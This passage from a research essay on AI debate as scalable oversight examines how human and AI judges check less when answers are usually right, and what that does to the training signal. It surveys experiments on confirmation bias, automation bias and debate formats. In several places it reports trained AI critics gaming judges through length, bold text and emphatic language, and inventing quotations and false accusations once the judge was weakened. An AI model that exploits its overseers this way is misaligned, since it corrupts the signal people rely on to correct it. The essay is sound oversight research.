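A judge can also escape this by fixing a rate of random checks in advance and keeping to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that an inspector who can commit to a random schedule gets lawful behaviour for as long as inspections remain. In the example, checking 13% of answers regardless of the record is enough to make good answers more rewarding than bad ones. Once the bad answers had disappeared, the judge would lose 0.13 per answer, compared with 1.1 at the equilibrium. It is hard, however, to keep checking when the checks never find a bad answer.

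### Debaters who forget how to expose lies

Irving and colleagues feared a similar cycle, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies and lying returns. In that cycle, the debaters lose the skill, so even an attentive judge never hears the refutation. A habituated judge may be given a good refutation and not read it. Each failure also makes the other worse. Debaters have less reason to keep the skill if refutations earn them nothing. If they stop objecting, the judge has to find the flaws alone, so each check takes more work and the judge stops checking at a higher error rate.

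Recovery is harder when the judge has stopped reading the debates than when the debaters have forgotten how to expose lies. If the judge still reads, debaters are rewarded for exposing lies once lying returns, so they can relearn the skill. If the judge doesn't read, exposing a lie brings no extra reward, so the judge has to start reading again first.

Irving and colleagues suggest sometimes drawing opponents from earlier stages of training, as the first version of AlphaGo, the Go program, did. This would give debaters some lies to practise refuting. It might also keep the judge alert, since less trained opponents would give more bad answers. Irving and colleagues don't expect this to work in every case, and they note that later versions of AlphaGo managed without it. That is only partly reassuring for debate, because Go is scored by fixed rules rather than by a judge who can get used to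 good answers.

### Choosing a winner without checking

A judge who must name a winner can't give both answers top marks, which protects against a judge who has only learned from the record. But it hardly affects a judge who is saving effort, because that judge can still pick a winner without reading either answer. If each answer is independently bad with probability x, picking one unread gives a bad winner with probability x. Checking one answer and switching to the other if it fails reduces that probability by 0.9x(1 − x), so checking is worth the effort when x is above 1.12%, instead of 1.11%. If one network plays both sides, its answers will often be bad together, so a check made only to choose between them is worth even less.

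A judge who doesn't check the answers may choose at random, which gives no training signal. More likely, the judge will go by something visible at a glance, such as length or a confident tone. Training then consistently rewards that feature instead of correctness. DeepMind's verbose critic exploited a preference of this kind.

Even a judge who reads both answers may miss important errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) showed people the steps a computer-using agent had taken, with summaries in between. The participants still missed small errors with large effects. They had no opponent to point out the errors, so we can't infer from the study how they would have done in a debate. But the result is a reason to doubt that a judge who has read an answer has also checked it.

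### When the answers really are good

If nearly all of a finished system's answers are good, inattention may do no harm. When 0.5% of answers are bad, the average loss per answer in the example is 0.5 if the user accepts everything and slightly more than 1 if the user checks everything. A user who knew the error rate would be sensible to skip the checking.

The judge's estimate of the error rate, however, depends on past checking. Suppose 5% of answers are bad and the judge checks 12% of answers, catching nine in ten of the bad ones it checks. The judge then finds a flaw in about 0.5% of all answers. Anyone who assumes all the other answers are good will believe the error rate is below 1.1% and stop checking, although the true rate is more than four times that. *Counting the Bandages* gives the rule "Autonomy is earned by checking." A long run of good answers justifies trust only to the extent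 that somebody would have noticed bad ones.

Training also continues to change the system. A network that gives a bad answer once in ten thousand attempts will rarely be rewarded for one, so bad answers could be slow to become common again. In the meantime, the judge's verdicts won't correct a decline in the answers, whatever its cause. The questions may change too. A judge who learned to relax on easy questions may do the same on hard ones, where the system is less reliable and its mistakes are harder to see.

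Irving and colleagues describe a related tension when they discuss debaters that try to manipulate the judge. Training is safer if the debaters stay honest throughout, and also if debate can correct a sudden large defection. They write that a system protected only by honesty is probably not stable under a large disturbance. If the judge is inattentive, training relies on the debaters' honesty alone, even while every answer is good.

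## Experiments with people who check mostly correct work

The arguments so far depend on people checking less when they expect good work. *Confirmation bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, comes closest to testing this in scalable oversight. In its two experiments, people judged an AI's answers knowing that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". A judge who always agreed with the AI would have been right 75% of the time, compared with 50% in ordinary consultancy experiments.

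### Questioning an AI that is usually right

In the first experiment, 192 people from the recruitment site Prolific each faced four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first said how likely they thought each answer was. They then questioned a language model for as long as they liked and gave new probabilities, without looking anything up elsewhere. The researchers had already put every question to the model, and gave each participant three that it had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong. (They name GPT-4 when introducing the experiment, but GPT-3.5 when describing the method.)

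Half the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. The instructions also suggested ways to expose mistakes, such as restarting the conversation so that the model couldn't keep defending an earlier one.

Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

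Participants were much less accurate when the model was wrong. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) answered it correctly. Given the overall accuracy of 71%, they must have been right in about 82% of the cases where the model was right. They therefore agreed with the model about 82% of the time when it was right and 62.5% of the time when it was wrong. If their agreement had been the model's reward, the training signal would have been the difference between these two rates, about 0.2. Someone who always agreed with the model would have been more accurate but would have provided no training signal.

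People caught the model's mistakes in fewer than 72 cases. In 20 of the 72, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had chosen the wrong one beforehand. In another 12, the participant learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules or apparently clicked the wrong option. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the 192, questioning the model exposed a contradiction or turned up helpful information.

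The probabilities people stated show the same partial scrutiny. Talking to the model multiplied the odds they assigned to its answer by about 4.5 on average when it was right, and by 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who started at even odds would end up 82% sure of a right answer and 69% sure of a wrong one.

### The effect of seeing both arguments

People who had read an argument for each answer were less swayed by the model. The odds they gave its answer rose by a factor of 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the others. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, and the researchers found no matching drop in accuracy when it was right. This is encouraging for debate, since two opposing arguments amount to a one-round debate.

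But Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned the analysis of accuracy when the model was wrong, so the result needs repeating. Their planned tests found no reliable improvement in overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. They also tested, as planned, whether the arguments widened the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones, and found no significant effect. That gap is close to the training signal.

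The arguments even made people's stated probabilities slightly worse on a standard forecasting score. People who hadn't seen the arguments tended to defer to the model with more confidence, which helps when the model is right 75% of the time. As with accuracy, a judge can improve this score by trusting the model more and checking less.

The experiment also leaves open how much of the deference came from expecting good answers. All the participants heard that the model was usually right, so there was no comparison group with a neutral expectation. In the study by Michael and colleagues, where the consultant was equally likely to defend either answer, dishonest human consultants still deceived judges 40% of the time. The 62.5% in this experiment is higher, but the questions and consultants differed too much for the gap to measure the effect of trust.

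### Twenty minutes of research

One objection is that the participants had little to check the model against, so in the second experiment Recchia and colleagues gave 106 British freelancers about 20 minutes to research each question online. Each freelancer answered 48 questions over several weeks, stating a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after doing their research. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

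Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. One task was to choose between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The translations differed by one word, and the first step suggested in the list was to look up the two alternatives.

The lists didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the first 67 participants, those with lists did slightly worse. This difference disappeared among the last 39, who could earn $15 for each correct answer and no longer had to use the full 20 minutes. However, a difference was also harder to detect in this smaller group.

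The more worrying result is that after 20 minutes of checking, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including those who earned money for being right. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so a reward based on their confidence would still have favoured right answers. But the reward for a wrong answer would have been higher after the checking than before.

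Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. They suggest that people became more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and confirming them is reassuring even if the error is in another part of the answer.

Other explanations are possible. The questions were hard, and web searches could have misled people even if they had never seen GPT-4's answer. Ten people did answer the questions without seeing it, and they were right 73% of the time, about the same as participants in the main experiment. But their scores varied much more. Two of them, with 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores in the main experiment clustered near GPT-4's 75%, as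 they would if people mostly followed it. Ten people are too few to show which explanation is right.

### Oversight or deference?

An earlier experiment had more hopeful results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could get reliable answers from an unreliable model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, just by talking to it. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects. The other came from QuALITY, the collection of reading questions that Michael and colleagues also used, and people had five minutes to answer questions on a story of about 5,000 words.

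| | People alone | Model alone, asked directly | Model alone, best method | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57.2% | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Reading questions | 48.6% | 59.2% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

On average, people using the model did better than both people alone and the model alone. These averages come from only four participants per task, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who did far better than the others without help. The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after every question, so participants could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The researchers acknowledge that this would be impossible when nobody knows the answer, which is when scalable oversight is needed.

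Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants sent fewer messages, on average, in conversations that led to a correct answer. On the exam questions, they averaged 4.5 messages when the answer was correct and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a second set of data, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants said they had cross-examined the model, but these results suggest that this may not explain their success. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

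A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Each question had four possible answers. If people who didn't know the answer guessed, an unaided score of 57.2% means they knew about 43% of the answers. If they accepted the model's answer to the remaining 57%, and it was right on 57.2% of those, their total would be

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%.

The participants scored 75.4%. For the reading questions, the same calculation gives 72%, about five points below their actual score on those questions, so cross-examination may have helped. The reanalysis also found that conversation length made no difference on the reading questions. The calculation favors deference because it assumes that the model does as well on questions people can't answer as on those they can.

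The lengths of the conversations don't prove that questioning the model was useless, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard and would get more of those wrong anyway. But the team's success is not by itself evidence of oversight. Combining what people know with what the model knows works only while people still know things the model doesn't, and debate is meant for questions where people have no such knowledge.

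### Persuasive consultants

People can also accept a wrong answer just because it is argued well. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with AI consultants and debaters arguing about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. To make a system more persuasive without training it, they had it write up to 16 versions of each argument and had a second model pick the most convincing one.

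As mentioned earlier, stronger consultants made judges less accurate in this experiment. Selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants more when they defended the wrong answer. But in debates, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo became more accurate as the systems grew more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped the opponent. With the most persuasive systems, human judges were right in 78% of consultancies and 88% of debates.

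Consultants in this experiment defended each answer equally often, so a record of good answers didn't cause the fall in accuracy. An AI that becomes more capable during training could therefore make consultancy less reliable even if the judge stays just as careful. A judge who also expects good answers would face both problems.

Khan and colleagues reviewed the 161 cases in which human judges chose the wrong answer. In 14% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge sided with the consultant without any plausible evidence. Inattention contributed to 25% of the mistaken debates, or about 3% of all debates, since 12% of debates ended in a mistake. Michael and colleagues' error analysis gives an equivalent figure of about 6%. Both figures are minimums, because an inattentive judge can also pick the right answer. They roughly measure how often paid judges miss something important when they have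 no reason to favour either side.

### An AI that picks its own side

In open consultancy, the judge has a good reason to trust the AI, because the AI has chosen the answer it believes. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, judges were about equally convinced whether the AI chose the right or the wrong answer. The design of the experiments rules out trust in the consultant as the explanation.

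For this comparison, the researchers reused consultancies in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, had defended each of the two answers to a question. They asked the model the same question directly and kept the consultancy in which it had defended the answer it gave. The judges, also AI models, had read ordinary consultancies and had no reason to think the consultant had chosen its side.

The judges were worse at rejecting wrong answers that the consultant would have chosen than wrong answers in general. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, training affects judges in a way that is separate from habituation, because as a system improves, it stops making easy mistakes and leaves the judge with the ones that are hardest to recognise.

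The debates in this comparison came from existing data in the same way, so judges had the same expectations in both conditions. The opponent's arguments therefore probably explain why judges noticed wrong choices more often in the debates. The comparison doesn't show whether those arguments would have the same effect on a judge who trusts the first debater.

Recchia and colleagues' first experiment found a similar pattern with human judges, who did know that the AI was usually right. They wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. Later evidence for debate comes from different situations. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people who already held views about COVID-19 judged claims about it more accurately after debates (70.1%) than after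 consultancies (60.0%). DeepMind's 2026 training run, described at the start, used an AI judge that couldn't change its expectations.

### Searching for rare objects

Psychologists have tested the effect of rarity more directly by giving people the same search task and changing only how often there is something to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

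Some of these misses may have been keypress mistakes. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, and the effect almost disappeared. People who nearly always answer "no" seem to get into a rhythm and press the key too soon. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many rare targets in harder, luggage-like pictures, even when they could correct themselves.

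Experts make the same kind of error at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

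The percentages won't carry over to debates. Searching a picture takes seconds, while following an argument can take many minutes, and nobody in these experiments pointed out the target. But the experiments do show that rarity alone can more than double the share of targets that people miss, even when they are trying to find them.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A judge can miss more flaws for two reasons. The judge may have become worse at telling flawed answers from sound ones, or may need more evidence before calling an answer flawed. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such experiments, separates the two. Let H be the share of flawed answers that the judge flags, and F the share of sound answers that the judge flags by mistake. Then

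sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 1.48 for 93% and −1.48 for 7%. The formulas assume that answers arouse varying amounts of suspicion, that flawed answers arouse more on average, and that the judge flags an answer when suspicion passes some threshold. Sensitivity is the difference in average suspicion between flawed and correct answers. The criterion is how far the threshold lies above or below the midpoint between those two averages.

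A judge who catches 93% of flaws and wrongly flags 7% of sound answers has a sensitivity of 1.48 + 1.48 = 2.95 (added before rounding) and a criterion of 0. A second judge catches 70% of flaws and wrongly flags 1% of sound answers. Since z(70%) is 0.52 and z(1%) is −2.33, this judge has a sensitivity of 2.85 and a criterion of 0.90. The second judge is almost as good at telling flawed answers from sound ones, but misses more than four times as many flaws because they need far more evidence to call an answer flawed.

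Work by Wolfe et al. (2007) suggests that when targets are rare, the main effect is that people become reluctant to report them. They also raise fewer false alarms.

Both kinds of change weaken training. If an answer is rewarded whenever the judge doesn't flag it, a sound answer earns 1 − F on average and a flawed one earns 1 − H. The training signal is the difference, H − F, which is 0.86 for the first judge and 0.69 for the second.

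A judge who wants as many verdicts as possible to be right should in fact become stricter about calling answers flawed as flaws become rare. If a share x of the answers are flawed, the best criterion is

c = ln((1 − x)/x) / d′.

For a judge with the first judge's sensitivity of 2.95, this gives the following results:

| Share of answers that are flawed | Flaws caught | Sound answers wrongly flagged | Accuracy of verdicts | Training signal |
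|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 7% | 93% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 77% | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.75 |
| 1% | 47% | 0.12% | 99.3% | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | 19% | 0.01% | 99.9% | 0.19 |

The judge in this table reads every answer with the same skill, but the signal still falls by more than three quarters. The fall is gradual because some flaws are obvious enough to convince even a very trusting judge, whereas in the earlier example of a judge with a strong prior, the signal disappeared suddenly because all the arguments were equally convincing. Someone who still catches 70% of flaws when only 1% of answers are flawed is more suspicious than accuracy alone would justify, which is good for training.

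A judge who has learned from the record that most answers are correct can be expected to shift their criterion. A judge who skims to save effort, or whose attention has lapsed, loses sensitivity instead. Lost sensitivity is harder to repair, because asking the judge to be more suspicious produces more false alarms without making it easier to tell which answers are flawed.

The same formulas apply to Recchia and colleagues' first experiment if disagreement with the model counts as flagging a flaw. Participants disagreed in 37.5% of the cases where the model was wrong and about 18% of those where it was right, which gives a sensitivity of only 0.6 and a criterion of 0.6. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of zero, the training signal would have been 0.24 instead of 0.20.

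So trust in the model explains only a small part of the weak signal. Participants mostly couldn't tell when the model was wrong. The calculation is crude because it pools different people and questions and assumes that trust didn't lower participants' sensitivity by making them less careful. Still, it suggests that on hard questions a judge needs help finding flaws, which is the opponent's job in a debate, more than encouragement to be suspicious.

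### When a better AI makes people less careful

The search experiments varied how often there was something to find, but the participants weren't relying on a machine. Research on automation bias covers people who are. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and to neglect evidence against it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group rated 82% and 46% correctly. Expertise helped a good deal but didn't fully protect the radiologists, and a judge in scalable oversight is by definition less expert than the system being judged.

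Dell'Acqua (2022) varied the quality of the AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications. Some recruiters had a better AI, some had a worse one and some had none. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and followed its recommendations more readily. Their assessments were less accurate than those of recruiters with the worse AI, who stayed more alert.

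This experiment comes closer to showing habituation than anything in the debate literature, because recruiters assigned at random to a better AI put in less effort. They lost more from inattention than they gained from the better AI, whereas in the previous section's effort calculations, a judge who checks less because answers have improved loses little overall.

That isn't the usual result. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which found that when an AI is better than people, the two together typically do worse than the AI alone. A better AI could therefore still improve the joint result, even if people waste some of its advantage. For debate, the recruiters' reduced effort matters more than their final accuracy, because the training signal depends on what the judge adds.

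The studies described earlier of people overseeing AI agents support the same conclusion, but less directly. No published experiment seems to compare how many errors people catch in the same kind of language-model output when errors are common and when they are rare.

### Following the same judges over time

No published study appears to have followed the same human judges while their debaters were being trained. Khan and colleagues' work comes closest, because the same pool of 21 judges read debates in successive batches over several weeks. Their accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92%.

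But this wasn't a test of habituation. The researchers changed the models, instructions and questions between batches. One side of every debate was wrong, so a judge never saw a run of debates in which both answers were good, however good the debaters became. The judges also received no feedback after their initial training, so they couldn't have learned that one kind of debater was usually right.

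A proper test would keep the same judges while the share of good answers rose from, for example, 60% to 99%, and measure what share of the bad answers they caught. It would be expensive. To estimate a catch rate of around 70% to within ten percentage points, researchers need about 80 bad answers. At the 99% stage, that means about 8,000 judgements, more than the 6,476 that Khan and colleagues collected in their whole project. Planting extra errors would reduce the number of judgements needed, but it would also give the judges a reason to stay alert.

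## Why yes/no questions may keep the judge neutral

Nobody has measured how quickly judges get used to good answers as debaters improve. But the format of the debate can leave the judge with no expected side to favour.

In the 2020 discussion that Abram Demski started, Kosoy was surprised to hear that the second debater might have to lie. She had always pictured a yes/no question, with one debater arguing for each answer. Demski treated her version as a proposal to use multiple-choice questions and assign the debaters their positions, which he said greatly reduced his worries about honest judging. Kosoy later added that habituation isn't a problem in yes/no debates either, because the judge doesn't know in advance which side is right.

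### What has to be random

Yes/no questions can keep the judge neutral only if the judge has no other reason to expect one side to be right. If one debater defended the truth more often than the other, the judge would learn to trust that debater. Tossing a coin to decide who argues for yes prevents this, and it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.

The speaking order matters too. In the digit-recognition experiment by Irving and colleagues, with six pixels, the honest debater won 87.4% of games when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second. When the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit, moving second raised the win rate by 14 points. If the honest debater always moved second, this advantage would look like an advantage of honesty. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had both debaters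 write at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker. They also swapped the order of the arguments, so 100 pairs of statements produced 200 debates.

Finally, "yes" has to be the right answer about half the time. If the judge learns that it is right 95% of the time, the training signal can vanish just as it can when the judge is 95% sure that the first debater is right.

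When all these conditions hold, expecting skilled debaters tells the judge nothing about who is right. The debater arguing for yes is as skilled as the one arguing for no, so

P(yes is right | both debaters are skilled) = P(yes is right) = 0.5.

In a yes/no debate, the debaters' skill only changes how much the judge can learn from the arguments. If better debaters raise the reliability of the arguments from 90% to 95%, the signal rises from 0.8 to 0.9. In a free-answer debate, better debaters also strengthen the judge's prior for the first answer, which can eliminate the signal.

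### Guessing instead of approving

A judge may still stop reading. An inattentive judge approves the expected answer in a free-answer debate, but has to guess in a balanced yes/no debate because neither answer is expected.

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time after reading a debate, but reads only half of them and guesses the rest. The debater with the true answer then wins

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%

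of the time, and the opponent wins 30%. The signal is 0.4 instead of 0.8.

Training on more debates can make up for guessed verdicts. Suppose a debater finds a better way of arguing that would raise its win rate from 50% to 60% before an attentive judge. If the judge guesses half the verdicts, the win rate rises only to 55%. Over 100 debates, chance typically moves a win rate by about five percentage points, so 60% is reasonably easy to distinguish from 50%, but 55% isn't. It takes 400 debates to distinguish 55% equally well. In general, if a judge guesses a share g of the verdicts, training needs about 1/(1 − g)² times as many debates, which is four times as many when g is 50% and 100 times as many when g is 90%.

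In their reviews of judge errors, Khan and colleagues linked inattention to wrong verdicts in about 3% of debates, and Michael and colleagues in about 6%. If inattentive judges were right as often as they were wrong, this suggests that they guessed in about 6% to 12% of debates. Making up for this would take roughly 13% to 29% more debates.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied how such errors affect reinforcement learning when a checker marks each answer right or wrong. In their mathematical model, the size of the training signal affects only the speed of learning, while its sign determines whether training eventually favors good or bad answers. They corrupted the rewards of a small model learning to write Python programs, and its accuracy rose or fell as predicted. Training with the judge who guesses half the time would take about three times as many steps, according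 to their formula for late training. The mathematical model ignores chance variation between samples, which may be why the figure is below four.

A judge who reads half the debates and approves the first answer in the rest leaves a signal of 0.4, the same as a judge who guesses in the rest, because the first debater gets the same reward for an unread truth as for an unread falsehood. The balanced format does have three other advantages.

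One reason yes/no questions may keep the judge neutral is that they give the judge a stronger incentive to read. In a balanced yes/no debate, reading cuts the risk of a wrong verdict from 50% to 10%. With the earlier losses of 100 for a mistake and 1 for a check, reading reduces the expected loss from mistakes by 40. Even if the judge loses only 10 for a mistake, the reduction is 4. These reductions don't shrink as the debaters improve.

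Yes/no questions also make inattention easier to notice. On test questions with known answers, a judge who would otherwise score 90% scores 70% if they guess half the time. But when the judge reviews first answers and 95% of them are right, a judge who approves half of them unread can still score above 90%.

The third advantage is that yes/no questions may make the judge's errors less systematic. A judge who approves whatever sounds like a good system's answer will reject a surprising truth every time the question comes up, so repeating the debate reinforces the mistake, whereas errors from random guessing average out.

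### When guesses follow a pattern

Few judges who skip the arguments pick a winner at random. If they pick the longer argument, a debater who writes more than its opponent wins all the unread debates instead of half. With half the debates unread, its win rate rises from 50% to 75%. The better way of arguing raised it only to 55%, so training would teach debaters to write more before it taught them to argue better.

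The signal can even become negative. If the longer argument always came from the debater with the false answer, the signal would be 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.1. In the model by Rad and colleagues, a negative signal drives out good answers.

Word limits reduce the influence of length, but an inattentive judge can still rely on other cues. Carro and colleagues told debaters to keep each turn within 100 words, mainly to hold people's attention. In DeepMind's 2026 training run, Kenton and colleagues found that limits of up to 150 words stopped the critic from winning through length. At 150 words, however, the critic turned to bold text and emphatic language. The researchers also worry that a limit keeps a critic from explaining a subtle error.

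### Two answers don't make a judge neutral

Researchers at Anthropic and New York University adopted the two-choice format in an agenda drafted by Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham. The judge trains on questions whose answers the researchers know, considers the whole transcript, and can leave a debate undecided if neither side is convincing.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes early experiments on QuALITY reading questions, which normally have four answer choices. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman said that researchers could "trivially cut out two of the choices" to fit the debate format.

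The experiments included a "blind" judge, a model that saw the question and the two answers but no arguments. It was right on about 67% of the held-out questions, so the answers alone contained some information about which one was correct. The judge that read the arguments scored 73% at first and 78% after training, so the arguments also helped. The blind judge's accuracy corresponds to a signal of 0.34, compared with 0.55 for the trained judge. Debaters can't increase the 0.34 by arguing better, so over half of the final signal may have had nothing to do with the arguments.

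Shuffling the labels doesn't make the judge neutral. Suppose most programs are free of security flaws. If half the questions ask whether a program is free of flaws and the other half ask whether it has one, "yes" is right half the time, but a judge who reads the question still knows that most programs have no flaws. The content of the answers has to be balanced, which requires knowing roughly how often each kind of answer is true.

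The judge may also have an opinion on the question itself. Carro and colleagues set up their experiments so that about half the judges started with the right belief about the general topic and half with the wrong one. This makes the group neutral on average, which is useful for measuring the effect of debate, but it doesn't make any single judge neutral. If every judge were 95% sure, half of them correctly, and the arguments were 90% reliable, the debate wouldn't change any verdicts. The true answer would win half the time, so the signal would be zero.

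### Questions whose answer is "it depends"

Demski passed on Misha Yagudin's objection to the proposal. Yagudin doubted that yes/no questions are ever really so simple. Many complex questions turn out to have answers like "it depends" or "both are wrong". The most useful reply may be that the question rests on a mistaken or vague assumption. An open question allows that reply, but a yes/no question rules it out, and the debate can turn into a dispute about what the question means.

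One debater can take "Does a higher minimum wage cause unemployment?" to mean any job losses at all, while the other takes it to mean a noticeable rise in the national unemployment rate. Both may then defend true statements, and whoever gets the judge to accept their reading wins. It would also be hard to say which debater training should reward.

Carro and colleagues had to guard against something similar, because they expected models trained to be truthful to drift towards a shared position and express it in different words. They therefore required each debater's reasoning to fit its assigned view of the whole topic. This keeps the positions apart, but it works because they had written pairs of statements in which one was clearly true.

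If debates can end undecided, as the Anthropic agenda allows, the judge at least needn't reward a debater for overclaiming, but the user still doesn't learn why the question has no simple answer. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance and successfully defend the admission. In the holiday example, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. A debater with an assigned answer can't do this. Adding a third option, such as "the question is badly posed", would allow such an argument if a debater were assigned to defend that option, but whoever writes the options would have to anticipate what is wrong with the question.

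### Someone has to defend the falsehood

No debater has to lie under the 2018 rules, but assigning sides forces one debater in every properly posed yes/no debate to defend a false answer. If the judge is right 90% of the time, in one debate out of ten training rewards whatever fooled the judge.

In an informal game devised by Irving and colleagues, two people saw a picture of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was before a judge who couldn't see it. Each could reveal a single pixel. The researchers recommended assigning sides at random, because otherwise both players might prefer to tell the truth, and the experiment wouldn't test lying. They found that lying successfully was extremely difficult when the players knew the game.

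Trained systems may become better liars than the people in that game. The critic in DeepMind's 2026 run earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. This effectively assigned it a side, although it had no formal one and one version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed.

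In an accompanying post, Kenton and colleagues say they mostly don't mind what the critic does, even if it lies, as long as the solver's first answer is correct, because they discard everything else after training. This is a fair defence of the training signal, but the same network learned both roles, and the researchers leave the effect of debate training on deception for future work.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they believe. This is somewhat reassuring, but it helps the judge only when the models' beliefs are right.

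Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did not force any debater to lie. A proposer answered a programming or logic problem, and a critic chose whether to agree. In three of the five pairs of models they tested, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in open consultancy and rejected right ones about as often.

In the other two pairs, the judge checked the answer much less once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's view as testimony. The judge is less tempted to do this in an assigned debate. A coin flip determines which answer each debater defends, so a debater's support for an answer is no evidence that it is correct, and the judge has to look at the reasons.

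### Where the two answers come from

In most experiments, the candidate answers come from a test or from the researchers. Outside experiments, someone has to produce them, and training a network on assigned sides teaches it to argue for an answer but not to find one. In a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes training copies of an AI to argue for and against any answer, or for alternative answers. Two alternative answers may both be wrong, so arguing for and against a single answer is more practical. The theory paper *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) likewise describes debate as two AI systems arguing over whether an AI's output is correct.

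Recent experiments use both formats:

| Study | Question | Who picks the answers | Which side a judge could expect to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Reading questions with two answers | Researchers assign them | Neither, apart from clues in the answers |
| Carro and colleagues | Pairs of true and false statements | Researchers assign them | Neither, apart from the judge's own beliefs |
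| Elasky and colleagues | Open programming and logic problems | The proposer answers and the critic agrees or disagrees | The proposer |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Open mathematics problems | The solver answers and the critic attacks | The solver |

The last two setups are closer to how a developer would train a system to give answers, but they are no longer balanced between yes and no. "Is this answer right?" has only two possible replies, but the proposer always argues for yes. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the stronger models could solve 60% to 74% of the problems by themselves. DeepMind's solver improved from roughly two-thirds accuracy to 75%. A judge who knew these figures would already lean towards yes, and would lean further as training succeeded.

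Elasky and colleagues allowed for this in their scoring, but correcting a score afterwards doesn't change what the judge expects. To balance the debates themselves, the trainer would have to show the judge as many wrong answers as right ones, but nobody can tell in advance which answers are wrong on the questions that people need debate for.

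## Debates before judges who already hold an opinion

Assigning sides by coin toss stops the judge from trusting one debater more than the other, but it doesn't remove the judge's own opinion on the question. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might just believe what they want to hear. If the judge already agrees with Alice's false opening statement, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind.

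### Belief bias and five ways to reduce it

Belief bias is the tendency to judge whether an argument is valid by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, the argument that all birds can fly and penguins are birds, so penguins can fly, is valid, although its first premise is false. People prone to belief bias call it invalid because they know that penguins can't fly. They also tend to accept the argument that all fish can swim and salmon can swim, so salmon are fish. Its conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, since penguins can swim too and aren't fish.

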